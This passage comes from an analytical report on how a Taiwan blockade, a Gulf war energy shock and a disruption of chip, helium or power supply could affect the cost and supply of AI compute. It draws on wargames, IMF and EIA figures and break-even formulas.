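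The real figures would probably be somewhat worse. The model includes Taiwan's last nuclear plant, which supplied about 6% of generating capacity and closed in May 2025 as CSIS was finishing the study. It also assumes aircraft can still carry out finished chips and bring in some hazardous chemicals and gases. A Taiwan escalation ladder for AI scenarios should therefore state at each level whether cargo flights continue.

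The next table gives the number of fixed games for each pairing and electricity in the base version as a percentage of normal.

| China's level | Taiwan stays near its coast | Taiwan fights in the zone | US fights in the zone | US strikes beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding | 2 games; below 50% from week 9 | 1 game; low of 61%, normal by week 14 | not played | not played |
| Submarines and mines | 1 game; about 30% from week 8 | 3 games; about a third by week 10 | 1 game; 100% from week 7 | not played |
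| Offshore attacks | not played | 1 game; averages about 50% after week 10 | 4 games; low of 35%, normal by week 13 | 1 game; 100% from week 9 |
| Wider war | not played | 1 game; 24% from week 8 | 2 games; zero in week 5, then 10% or less | 4 games; low of 13%, not back to normal by week 20 |

A more violent blockade can leave Taiwan with more electricity. When China only boarded ships and Taiwan's forces stayed near the coast, nobody died, but just 13% of merchant ships got through and electricity supply kept falling. When China attacked ships openly and the American navy escorted convoys, electricity fell to 35% of normal but then returned to 100%. In the process, 202 merchant ships were lost, about 11% of the sailings, and 25 American warships were put out of action. For chip buyers, a long campaign of boardings could be worse than a naval war that the escorts win.

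The response to a Chinese escalation often matters more than the escalation itself. In scenarios where Taiwan fought alone, Chinese submarines and mines left it with about a third of its electricity, but they disrupted supply only briefly when American forces joined the fighting.

In the games with a wider war, the main problem was the power grid. When American forces stayed inside the zone, cargo imports recovered by week 11, but Chinese bombing kept electricity at 10% of normal or less. The staff reran that game with a hardened grid that took half as much damage and recovered twice as fast, and electricity averaged about 75%. The definition of any level at which China bombs Taiwan should therefore include whether it bombs the grid, because cargo imports are a poor guide to chip production if the factories have no power.

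These results assume that both sides stay at the same level for 20 weeks, which Cancian considers unlikely. He uses the pairings to find out which side would be under pressure to escalate. In the boarding game, Taiwan was under pressure because it was slowly losing its electricity. When Taiwan's navy fought back, it destroyed hundreds of Chinese vessels within weeks, and the pressure moved to China.

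### Quarantine and blockade

In international law a blockade is an act of war between states that prevents all ships, enemy and neutral, from reaching a coast or port. A quarantine is selective and should be proportionate to a particular threat. President Kennedy used the word in 1962 when American warships stopped offensive weapons on their way to Cuba. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, pointed out at the CSIS launch that China regards Taiwan as its own territory, so it could call almost any operation a quarantine or a law-enforcement action, however much force it used. Analysts therefore can't assign an escalation level based on the name China chooses.

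An earlier CSIS study, republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), distinguishes a quarantine from a blockade by who leads the operation and what it is for. Law-enforcement forces lead a quarantine to demonstrate China's power without severely cutting Taiwan's trade. A blockade is the next level of escalation. In the 2025 wargames, however, a campaign by coast guard and militia alone stopped most merchant ships.

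The two results are compatible because they describe operations of different sizes. The 2024 study includes a quarantine of a single port, while the boarding games cover every approach to the island. Chip supply would be fairly safe in the smaller operation if fuel ships could use other ports. A checkable definition needs to state which ports are affected, what share of ships is turned back and whether LNG tankers are among them. A lower level, for example, might be "Chinese coast guard inspects ships bound for one port, and at least 80% of normal cargo still reaches Taiwan".

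### A ladder of trade measures

Governments can also escalate without sending ships. The CSIS games leave purely economic pressure out, so a scenario needs a separate ladder for it. One could have four levels:

- A government requires exporters of a named product to obtain a licence, and some sales continue.
- A government bans exports of a named product to a named country, as China did with gallium in 2024 and the United States did with high-bandwidth memory that December.
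- A government penalises foreign companies that deal with its opponent. China, for example, could sanction firms that do business with Taiwan.
- A government stops most trade with its opponent and uses force against ships that continue it.

The first three levels are easier to check than acts of war because official notices name the product, the country and the date the rule takes effect. The analyst should also record the announcement date, because buyers can stockpile between the two dates, as Samsung's Chinese customers did before the American memory ban. Modelling the supply as lost from the announcement would have overstated the early damage.

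Economic pressure can also lead to a quarantine. In 2025 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, and a centre at Taiwan's National Chengchi University ran an exercise called "Energy Siege" to test how China might move from diplomatic and economic pressure to interrupting Taiwan's energy imports (FDD, 2025). FDD thought China would try to exhaust Taiwan under a cover of legality. In that case, the trade and military ladders would have to overlap, linked by customs inspections.

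### Whether one conflict makes another more likely

A war in the Gulf could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely by tying up American forces. Cancian notes that even before the Gulf war, Asian allies worried that the United States was moving forces from Asia to the Middle East. Escort ships in the Gulf can't also protect convoys to Taiwan, and the CSIS games show how much Taiwan would depend on those convoys. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute warned that too much American unpredictability could tempt Beijing to test Trump's commitment.

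Other specialists put more weight on politics between China, Taiwan and the United States. Lonnie Henley, a former American defence intelligence officer, expects China to attack only if it decides that peaceful unification has become impossible. He thinks it would then attack even if it doubted its military strength. If he is right, an American fleet in the Gulf might affect the timing of an attack more than the decision to attack. China has not blockaded Taiwan in nine months of the Gulf war, which counts slightly against a strong link between the Gulf and Taiwan, but this is a single case.

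There is a stronger case that two crises would do more damage together than separately. If Hormuz closed, Taiwan would have to compete for LNG from elsewhere, and its stocks could be lower when a blockade began. Lower gas stocks may have only a modest effect on chip production, because in the CSIS model chip factories keep running after the gas runs out. Lower coal stocks would do more harm. If Taiwan had burned an extra week's worth of coal to replace Gulf gas, a complete blockade would stop chip production roughly a week earlier. An analyst can include both crises in a scenario without claiming that either conflict causes the other.

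### Why a ladder is not a sequence

Analysts often mistake an escalation ladder for a timetable, in which a conflict climbs one level at a time and stops at the top. Cancian describes one such climb as plausible, in which China boards ships, Taiwan fights back, China sends submarines and the United States intervenes, but he warns that the pairings don't predict how a campaign would unfold.

The free-play games took several other paths. In one, China opened with a mass strike that destroyed much of Taiwan's navy and air force, skipping the lower levels. In another, the United States refused to escort convoys and instead had its forces board Chinese merchant ships at distant straits such as Malacca, a move the Taiwan ladder does not include. A third reached full convoy battles before China and Taiwan began to negotiate. The last ended with China and Japan agreeing to escort Taiwan's merchant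 ships together. Two of the five games reached the highest level, even though most teams were reluctant to escalate. They often made a small move as a signal, and the other side misread it.

The games are better evidence of which moves are possible than of how likely they are, so two out of five is not an estimate of probability. The 50 participants included retired generals and admirals but nobody from China, and each game covered only three to five weeks. CSIS also told players to make the most effective moves they could, without trying to guess what real governments would do.

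The Gulf war also escalated unevenly. It began with an intense air campaign and calmed down in April. The strait reopened in June and closed again in July. A chip buyer who planned to stockpile once the lower levels appeared would have had no time.

A better scenario describes a path, giving the level on each track, the number of weeks spent there, and the stocks carried over from one stage to the next. Suppose a complete blockade of Taiwan lasts 28 days and then lifts for 22 days, about as long as Hormuz stayed open in the summer. Taiwan starts with enough coal to run its power stations for 58 days, so 30 days' worth is left when the blockade lifts. If ships replace seven days' worth during the pause, a second blockade would exhaust the coal in 37 days. Assuming that Taiwan again had 58 days of coal would put the halt in chip production three weeks too late.

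## Estimate what an energy price shock does

Once a scenario specifies how long a conflict keeps gas off the market, an analyst can estimate how the loss affects the cost of computing. Losing LNG raises the price of gas, which raises the wholesale price of electricity, which raises the running costs of chip factories and data centres. The percentage rise shrinks at each step. The shock also acts through interest rates and investors, and these effects could do more damage because they involve far larger sums than electricity bills.

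### From lost gas to the price of electricity

Gas users can't cut back quickly, so even a modest loss of supply raises the price a lot. Economists measure this with elasticity, the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. If a share x of supply disappears and the elasticity is ε, then

new price ÷ old price = (1 − x)^(−1/ε)

The Gulf war allows one rough estimate of ε. About 20% of the world's LNG used to pass through Hormuz. EconoTimes' *Dutch TTF Gas Contract Rises 6.6% to €93.29 Amid Gulf Disruptions* (2026) reports that LNG shipments from the Middle East in late October 2026 were about 80% below their level a year earlier. The market had therefore lost roughly 16% of its supply. The *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) shows the average price of European gas rising from $11.27 per million British thermal units (MMBtu)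 in February to $28.51 in October, an increase of 153%. East Asian gas rose from $10.82 to $28.59, an increase of 164%.

The European figures imply an elasticity of about 0.19. At that value, losing the full 20% would raise the price to 3.2 times its old level, or about $36. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, which Epoch AI cites, estimated $40 for a year-long closure.

The two figures are close partly by luck. The calculation ignores extra exports from North America, and it fits the spring badly. In early April almost nothing was getting through the strait, yet the price had risen by only about 70%. Buyers could still draw on stored gas then, and many probably expected a short war. By October, European storage was below its seasonal average and winter was close. A scenario should therefore specify how long a closure lasts as well as how much gas it removes, and let the price rise as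 stocks fall.

Electricity prices follow gas prices because the last power plant needed to meet demand usually sets the wholesale price that every plant in use receives, and that plant often burns gas. Grid operators use the cheapest plants first and add more expensive ones until supply meets demand. Gas plants are often last because their fuel is expensive and they can start and stop quickly. Gas can therefore set the price for much of the year while generating a minority of the electricity.

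A gas-fired power station that turns half of its fuel's energy into electricity burns about 6.8 MMBtu per megawatt-hour. That much gas cost $77 at February's European price and $194 at October's. If we assume for illustration that everything else, such as maintenance and carbon permits, costs $23 per megawatt-hour, the station's price rises 117%, from $100 to $217. The average electricity price rises less, because wind, nuclear or coal stations set the price in some hours.

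The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) reports that average spot prices in the European Union and Japan were over 30% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. A 70% rise in gas would have raised the illustrative station's price by 54%. This suggests that the hours in which gas set the price account for a little over half of the average. If that share held in October, electricity cost about 65% more than before the war. This estimate is rough because it combines a comparison with the previous year and one with February.

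Utilities can limit the rise by burning more coal, as several Asian and European countries have done, but this would use up stocks that Taiwan would need in a blockade.

Regions differ in how much gas they burn and where they get it. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea generate 30–40% of their electricity from gas and import it by sea, so they pay close to the world price. Mainland China generates only 3% from gas, so a gas price shock would give Chinese chip factories and data centres a cost advantage. The United States generates about 40% from gas but produces its own, and its wholesale electricity prices stayed broadly stable in the second quarter.

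Taiwan's chip factories don't pay a spot price for power either. The state-owned utility charges them tariffs that the government controls, so a rise in gas prices reaches TSMC's bills late, and how much of it gets passed on depends on politics. Taiwan subsidises residential power relative to industrial power, which suggests that factories would bear more than an equal share of any increase.

### The break-even price for a chip factory

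Suppose a factory spends a share s of its revenue on power and keeps a share m as operating profit. If the power price rises to k times its old level, the extra cost is s(k − 1) of revenue. The profit vanishes when the extra cost equals m:

s(k − 1) = m, so k = 1 + m/s

Epoch AI's estimate that TSMC spent under 3% of its 2024 revenue on electricity looks slightly low. TSMC used 25,550 gigawatt-hours that year, according to *A Practitioner of Green Power*, the environmental chapter of its 2025 sustainability report. At NT$3.81 per kilowatt-hour, the industrial average that Epoch AI used, that electricity would cost NT$97 billion, or 3.4% of the year's revenue of NT$2.89 trillion.

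In 2025 TSMC bought about 28,760 gigawatt-hours of electricity. It estimated that saving 900 gigawatt-hours had cut its costs by NT$3.85 billion, which implies a price of about NT$4.28 per kilowatt-hour. At that price its electricity bill was NT$123 billion, or 3.2% of its revenue of NT$3.81 trillion. Electricity's share of revenue fell even though electricity became more expensive, because revenue grew faster than the bill.

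With power at 3.3% of revenue (s) and a profit margin of 50% (m), k is about 16, so TSMC would still make a profit until power cost about 16 times as much as before. If its tariff had risen as much as East Asian gas prices had by October, to 2.6 times the old level, its margin would have fallen from 50% to about 45%. European gas passed €300 per megawatt-hour in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to The Brussels Times' *European gas price peaks at just over €80* (2026). That was roughly nine times its price just before the Gulf war. Epoch AI knows of no broad shutdown among Europe's most profitable factories then.

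TSMC could rationally keep a factory running even if power rose above the break-even multiple of 16 times its old price. Operating costs include depreciation, which spreads the price of equipment over its life, and TSMC has already paid for that equipment. But it would probably postpone new factories at power prices well below that level, and its suppliers of wafers, gases and chemicals would pass on their own higher energy costs.

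The multiple is also high because AI chips are exceptionally profitable. A hypothetical maker of ordinary chips with a 10% margin, spending 5% of its revenue on power, would make no profit if the price of power tripled. AI servers need ordinary chips too, so a scenario with a very large price shock should include a separate check on their makers.

TSMC is reducing its exposure by buying renewable power. It has signed agreements for 7.3 gigawatts of capacity, which it expects to supply about 15,800 gigawatt-hours a year once developers finish every project. That is over half of the electricity it used in 2025. Renewables covered only 11.4% of consumption at its Taiwanese sites that year, so most of this protection is still to come. The break-even formula also assumes that TSMC can buy the power it needs at some price, which rationing would prevent.

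### Running and planned data centres

The same formula works for a data centre, but the margin is much wider for a running site than for a planned one, because the running site's owner has already paid for the chips and the building.

Epoch AI's April calculation assumed that an H100 earned about $2 an hour. By mid-October customers were paying $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The transaction price is the safer figure because customers paid it, and it comes to $24,000 a year if they rent the chip around the clock. Electricity for the chip costs $1,000 a year at American prices, or about 4% of that revenue.

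The next table adds illustrative figures for the other costs. The second column assumes that electricity costs twice as much as in the United States.

| One rented H100 for a year | American site | Site with dearer power |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Electricity | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Other running costs | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Chip and building, spread over their life | $14,400 | $14,400 |
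| Profit | $3,600 | $2,600 |
| Power price at which a planned site makes no profit | 4.6 times the old price | 2.3 times |
| Power price at which a running site stops covering its costs | 19 times | 9.5 times |

A 65% rise in electricity prices, the rough estimate for October, would add $1,300 to the costs of the site with more expensive power. This would halve its profit and raise its total costs by 6%, less than the 10–20% increase at which Epoch AI thinks developers might drop some projects. If electricity prices had risen by 155%, as much as gas prices, total costs would have risen by 14% and the site would have lost money. The effect on planned sites in Europe and Asia therefore depends heavily on how often gas sets the electricity price.

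Developers also have to guess how long high prices will last. A site they approve in late 2026 may open in 2028, so they care more about the power price they expect in 2028 than the price at approval. Europe and Asia could find other energy sources by then, and new American export terminals could lower the world gas price.

Rents have risen by much more than power bills. The increase from $2 to $2.74 an hour adds about $6,500 a year, over six times the American chip's electricity bill. At the old rent, both illustrative sites would have lost money before any rise in power prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* had already reported a 40% increase in H100 rents by April. Epoch AI expected that rising rents could keep marginal projects viable, and that Nvidia could cut its prices if too many customers could not afford the power. The H100 is only a stand-in here, because new sites mostly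 install newer chips that do more work per watt.

To carry the result forward, an analyst needs the share of new capacity that disappears:

share lost = e × c × (1 − r)

where e is the share of planned capacity in regions with dearer power, c is the share of that capacity that developers cancel, and r is the share of cancelled capacity that they rebuild elsewhere. About 28% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to countries other than the United States, and some of those burn little imported gas. If e is 15%, c is 20% and r is 50%, all purely for illustration, the world loses 1.5% of its new capacity. American sites are already short of power, however. If they can't take any of the cancelled projects, r is zero and the loss doubles to 3%.

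### Whether American gas is insulated

These losses are small mainly because most new capacity is in the United States, where gas has stayed cheap. In April Epoch AI expected gas to stay cheap there in the short run because the export terminals were full. A few weeks earlier, Wang (2026) had argued in *Energy volatility is turning AI's power demand into a near term US challenge* that the country was more vulnerable. When European prices rise, exporters have a strong incentive to send gas there, which leaves less at home and raises American gas prices and then electricity prices.

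The EIA's successive forecasts can serve as a test because two of them predate the war. They cover the natural gas price at Henry Hub, a Louisiana pipeline junction used as the American benchmark. In its November outlook, the EIA (2025) expected $4.00 for 2026. In January, Iraola, writing for the EIA, forecast just under $3.50 for 2026 and nearly $4.60 for 2027, when growing LNG demand would tighten the market.

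| Date of EIA forecast | Henry Hub in 2026, per MMBtu | Henry Hub in 2027, per MMBtu |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $4.00 | not forecast |
| January 2026 | just under $3.50 | nearly $4.60 |
| August 2026 | $3.44 | $3.31 |
| November 2026 | $3.37 | $2.88 |

Wang's prediction has failed so far. American gas became cheaper than the EIA had expected, while European and Asian gas more than doubled in price. The American summer average was $2.93, 6% lower than a year earlier despite exceptional heat, according to Enerdata's *US Henry Hub gas prices declined by 6% despite record summer heat* (2026). In October, European gas cost more than eight times the American average for the year.

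Epoch AI's explanation covers only part of what happened, because exports rose above their old ceiling. They averaged 15.1 billion cubic feet a day in 2025, and the EIA expects 17.6 billion for 2026, up from the 16 billion it forecast a year earlier, as new equipment starts up at the Corpus Christi terminal in Texas and at Golden Pass. Exports turned out higher than expected, and the price lower. This was possible because American producers raised output by 5.4 billion cubic feet a day, while exports grew by 2.5 billion and domestic consumption by 0.5 billion. Warm weather also helped, and the EIA warns that severe cold could still cause temporary price spikes.

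Exports do affect the American price at the margin. In August the EIA raised its forecast of gas stocks partly because LNG terminals closed for maintenance were taking less gas. The limit on exports also keeps rising. On 1 December the government allowed Corpus Christi to export 15.45% more, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Approves Additional LNG Exports from Corpus Christi LNG* (2026).

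Over a decade, Wang's argument looks stronger. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects American gas export capacity to nearly double by 2031 and power stations to need up to 17 billion cubic feet more gas a day by the mid-2030s. It thinks the Henry Hub price will approach $5 per MMBtu by 2035, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *WoodMac Research Predicts Henry Hub Rises to $5/MMBtu by 2035* (2026).

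A scenario that lasts less than a year can reasonably keep American gas at its baseline price. A longer one should include a case in which the price rises to $5. An increase of about $2 would add $14 per megawatt-hour to the cost of running a gas-fired power station. If an H100 and its share of the site use 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year, the owner would pay about $160 more a year, which is under 1% of the chip's annual rent. So even if Wang is right, higher gas prices alone would hardly slow American data centres. Higher household bills might do more harm by strengthening local opposition to new sites.

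### Inflation, interest rates and a recession

Cheap gas does not protect American developers from the wider economic effects of a war. Oil costs about the same in the United States as elsewhere, and in October it was above $100 a barrel. Expensive energy raises firms' costs and leaves households with less to spend. Central banks may keep interest rates high to contain inflation, and nervous investors may sell shares or demand higher returns on loans.

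The International Monetary Fund (IMF) modelled the effects of an energy price shock in April. The figures in the next table come from its *War Darkens Global Economic Outlook and Reshapes Policy Priorities* (2026), except the severe scenario's oil and gas prices, which come from NTD's *IMF Cuts Growth Outlook*.

| IMF scenario | Main assumptions | World growth in 2026 | Inflation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
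| Reference | Short war; energy prices up 19% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Adverse | Sharper rise in energy prices; some tightening of finance | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Severe | Disruption into 2027; oil at $110, then $125; European gas up 200%; sharp tightening of finance | 2%, and again in 2027 | over 6% |

By October, energy prices were far above those in the reference scenario. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes that oil averages $95.74 a barrel in 2026, nearly 41% more than in 2025. The IMF still expects growth of 3.1%, with inflation at 4.7%. An analyst who chose a row of the April table by energy price alone would have been too pessimistic about growth.

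The IMF mainly credits AI investment for supporting global growth, according to *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026). Rerouted trade, government aid and stored fuel also helped, according to *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026). Fuel stocks are now lower, so they offer less protection against another shock. The IMF also finds that price rises do more lasting damage when supplies physically disappear than when traders only fear a loss. A scenario should state which of these it assumes.

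If AI investment is supporting the world economy, a fall in that investment would weaken the economy just when developers were finding it harder to raise money. The IMF warns that investors could lose confidence in AI profits, which would cut investment, push down share prices and tighten credit. Lower share prices would make it more expensive for developers to raise capital by issuing stock. The October outlook includes a scenario that combines stress in commodity and bond markets, so it is a better starting point for estimating these financial effects than an oil price alone.

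The IMF's central forecast is a poor guide to a long closure of Hormuz. It assumes that oil and gas shipments through the strait resume by March and that the boom in AI demand moderates, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026). An analyst modelling a closure through 2027 has to replace the shipping assumption before using any of the growth figures.

The effect of interest rates on a data centre is easy to calculate. A borrower who repays a loan L in equal yearly amounts over n years at interest rate i pays

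yearly payment = L × i ÷ (1 − (1 + i)^(−n))

Raising the interest rate on a five-year loan from 6% to 8% increases the payments by 5.5%. If the $14,400 in the H100 table were entirely loan payments, the owner would pay about $790 more a year. A 79% rise in the price of electricity would cost the American site the same amount. Interest rates matter more now that the hyperscalers' capital spending is overtaking their operating cash flow.

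A recession or a fall in share prices could also make companies spend less on AI. Suppose AI capital spending stays flat in 2027. Additions of compute would then grow by a factor of about 1.3 instead of the baseline's 1.9 to 2.1, so developers would add roughly a third less that year, compared with a reduction of only 1.5–3% from the cancelled European and Asian projects in the earlier example. However, the evidence for a spending freeze is much weaker, since AI investment grew through the first months of the war. Anyone who includes a freeze in a scenario would need to explain what would make investors retreat.

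### Money from the Gulf

The Gulf states' investment funds are the most direct financial link between the war and AI. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz. In April, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were exporting over 5 million barrels a day through pipelines that bypass it. Selling a quarter as much oil at prices 41% higher would bring in about 35% of the old revenue. This rough estimate treats the region as a single exporter, but Kuwait and Qatar lack such pipelines and will have lost more.

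The funds could keep investing for some time without that income by selling other holdings. The funds of the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold over $5 trillion, so investing $50 billion a year in AI, for example, would take about 1% of their assets each year. But their governments might want the money for their budgets, or prefer safer investments after Iran's attacks on the region. In mid-March, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they didn't plan to change their investment strategies, but the war was then two weeks old.

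A withdrawal of Gulf money would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than the hyperscalers, which can draw on their own profits and a worldwide bond market. In April Epoch AI noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly planning to list their shares as soon as this year, and that Gulf investors could potentially provide many billions of dollars. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a leaked 2025 memo that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest. An analyst should therefore model the loss for each developer as well as for the whole industry. If a developer planned to raise $60 billion, including $10 billion from the Gulf, and found no replacement, it would lose a sixth of its funding, even though $10 billion is only about 1% of worldwide AI capital spending.

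## Estimate what a break in chip supply does

A developer that loses funding or pays more for power can still buy some chips. When a supply break means chips can't be bought at any normal price, the analyst has to count the missing chips instead of adding up costs.

### From a halted factory to a lost share

The calculation needs five facts: which production step stops and for how long, what share of new AI chips passes through it, how long customers' stocks last, how much of the missing output other suppliers can replace, and how long the step takes to restart. One formula combines them:

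share of a year's chips lost = f × (1 − s) × (D + R − I) ÷ 52

Here f is the share of new chips that depends on the step, and s is the part of that share that substitutes replace. D is the length of the halt in weeks, R is the restart time, and I is the number of weeks stocks last.

Suppose, for illustration, that a blockade halts Taiwanese production for 26 weeks, the factories need another 13 to restart, and buyers abroad hold four weeks' worth of chips. That leaves a 35-week gap. If Taiwan supplies 90% of new AI chips and nobody can replace that supply, the world loses 0.9 × 35 ÷ 52, or 61%, of a year's new AI chips. Each extra week of stock held abroad would reduce the loss by a little under 2 percentage points.

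Stocks of chips are easy to overestimate. TSMC had 80 days of inventory at the end of March 2026 (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026) and 87 days at the end of June (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). These figures compare the value of all TSMC's inventory with its daily costs, so they don't measure how long finished chips would last. TSMC attributed the increases mainly to the start-up of its 2-nanometre process. Much of the inventory is therefore probably unfinished wafers, which a blockade would trap in Taiwan.

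Customers don't seem to hold many spare chips either. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in July that the company checks the progress of AI data centres and their racks to make sure its chips don't end up in storage. By October it was sending teams to inspect construction and power supply at American sites, according to the transcript in 张's *台积电法说会*. Bloomberg Economics expects a blockade to exhaust the world's chip inventories within weeks.

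### Taiwanese logic and packaging

Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 92%, and Bloomberg Economics puts it at 62%. Bloomberg uses production capacity in 2024, while Akimitsu's figure relies partly on research from 2021, and the two probably also define "most advanced" differently.

For AI chips the disagreement matters less than it seems, because a working chip also needs advanced packaging. TSMC does about 90% of that work and has no advanced packaging plant in the United States yet. If Taiwan closed, output could be no higher than the scarcer of the two inputs allowed:

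surviving output = min(surviving logic, surviving packaging) = min(38%, 10%) = 10%

So even with Bloomberg's lower figure for logic, a complete closure would stop about 90% of AI chip production.

Other packaging firms could replace some of this, but probably not much. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was tight enough to limit his customers' growth, and he welcomed EMIB-T, a competing method from Intel, as a way to take on some of the work. Intel and the other firms that take TSMC's overflow would have little spare capacity in a crisis. Customers would probably also have to redesign their chips for a different packaging method.

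### What Arizona can finish without Taiwan

TSMC makes advanced chips in Arizona, but in December 2025 it still had to ship the wafers back to Taiwan for assembly and testing, according to TrendForce (2025). In mid-2026 many of the chips still went to Asia for advanced packaging, TrendForce reported. If Taiwan were cut off today, the Arizona plant could keep making processors, but few would become finished AI chips.

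This will change in stages. TSMC expects its second Arizona factory to start volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027. The packaging company Amkor expects to begin production at its campus in Peoria, near Phoenix, in early 2028, according to In Business Phoenix's *TSMC-Amkor Deal Connects More of Arizona’s Chip Supply Chain*. TSMC plans to open its own first packaging plant in Arizona by 2029. A second Japanese factory should start making 3-nanometre chips in 2028.

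A scenario should therefore give the year of the blockade. In late 2027, two American factories could be making advanced wafers with no large packaging plant nearby. By 2030, the same blockade would stop a smaller share of AI chips, if TSMC and Amkor keep to their schedules.

TSMC's longer-term plans are less useful for this calculation. Its current plans for Arizona include six logic factories and two packaging plants, and in July it announced more, bringing the planned investment to $265 billion. Wei gave no dates for the latest $100 billion because the pace depends on demand.

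### Korean memory

If a war cut off South Korea's supply, AI chip designers would lose SK Hynix and Samsung and have to rely on Micron, which makes 18% of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Even if Micron, for illustration, switched enough production from ordinary memory to raise that output by half, world supply would be 27% of its earlier level.

South Korean memory production also depends on Taiwan. TSMC uses its 3-nanometre process to make base dies, the bottom layers of some high-bandwidth memory stacks. A blockade of Taiwan could therefore reduce this production once stocks of base dies ran out.

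An analyst shouldn't add the Taiwanese and Korean losses. If Taiwan's closure leaves enough packaging for 10% of normal output and Korea's leaves enough memory for 18%, output with both closed is still 10%. Korea's closure makes a difference mainly when Taiwan stays open or reopens first.

### Helium

The Gulf war has tested chipmakers' ability to cope with the loss of helium, an important material. Taiwan's chipmakers depended on Qatar more than any other major buyer did. In 2025, they bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026).

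Qatar shut down its helium production after strikes on its gas facilities, the Taipei Times reported in March. That removed about 30% of the world's supply. Chip factories use helium to carry heat away from the chips and have no affordable substitute. Neon could do the same job, but the physicist Moses Chan thinks it might cost 10,000 times as much, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

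Most of Taiwan's chip production continued, although the formula, using 88% and no substitutes, would have predicted that it would stop once stocks ran out. Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, reports that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruption by the end of July. In November the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any plant shutting down. TSMC's revenue rose from $40.2 billion in the second quarter to $46.7 billion in the third, and it shipped more wafers.

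Chipmakers coped by drawing on stocks, changing suppliers and paying more. In April TSMC said it had safety stocks and bought helium from suppliers in several regions. SK Hynix had said much the same in March. By July the United States had become the main source of helium and other rare gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026).

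The spot price of helium had doubled by early April, according to IBS Electronics' *Taiwan chip industry urges helium and natural gas stockpiles backs nuclear restarts*. The supplier Airgas was cutting deliveries to some customers by half. In June Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, announced price rises averaging over 30%, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

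The 88% figure was misleading because helium from Texas works as well as helium from Qatar. The effect on chipmakers depended on how much of the world's supply had disappeared and whether they could outbid other users for the rest. If, for illustration, chip factories use a quarter of the world's helium, the 70% that remained would be nearly three times what they needed. Chipmakers who could pay faced higher prices rather than a break in supply, though some had less to choose from. Polar Semiconductor, which has a factory in Minnesota, said one of its three helium suppliers had restricted allocations.

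A second helium shock would be harder to absorb. China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July to protect its own supply (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East*). Asian chipmakers now rely heavily on the United States for helium, and Taiwan had no strategic reserve in April, according to its chip industry association. A scenario that adds American export limits to the Gulf war should therefore assume a much lower value of s than chipmakers achieved in 2026.

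### Rationed electricity

A power shortage can stop a chip factory even if it has all the materials it needs. FDD's "Energy Siege" exercise found that a squeeze on Taiwan's LNG imports could halve its electricity supply within weeks. Fox News reported that the government might then have to choose between powering hospitals and chip plants. In the CSIS wargames, chip factories had priority for electricity, but nobody knows what a government would choose with patients at risk, so a scenario should include a case where the factories lose that priority.

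The amount of chip production lost also depends on how the government rations power. Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, said in July that a chip factory that shuts down in a blackout can't resume production for 90 days. If he is right, a factory loses 91 days of production in a one-day blackout and 97 in a one-week blackout, so the number of blackouts matters far more than their length.

Suppose the factories lose half of their electricity. If the government closes half of the factories and keeps the rest at full power, about half of production continues. If it rotates one-week blackouts among all of them, every factory soon stops, because none gets the 90 days of steady power it needs to restart. Blackouts may also ruin wafers in production. If Gelsinger's 90 days cover only restarting the machines, the first new AI chips would ship roughly 16 weeks after that.

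Taiwan's economics ministry rejected Gelsinger's warning, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The ministry said nearly all Taiwanese chip companies had kept operating after major earthquakes in 1999 and 2024, and that Taiwan had met foreign demand throughout the pandemic. It also cited Taiwan's diversified oil and gas suppliers and the state utility's spare generating capacity, which exceeded 10% on 342 days in 2025.

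This is a good answer to worries about the Gulf, since Taiwan found gas elsewhere and TSMC's output grew through the war's first seven months. It does little to address the blockade that Gelsinger described, because spare generating capacity is no help without fuel, and Australian gas has to arrive by sea just as Qatari gas does. In April, Taiwan's chip industry association called for bigger LNG reserves, according to index.vn's *Taiwan's chip industry urges strategic stockpiling of helium and LNG*.

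### Bloomberg Economics' five paths for Taiwan

In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics published the most detailed public estimate of what a Taiwan crisis would cost the world economy. It describes five paths that relations between China and Taiwan could take over five years: a war involving the United States, a blockade, higher tension without a major crisis, the status quo, and rapprochement. It considers higher tension the most likely.

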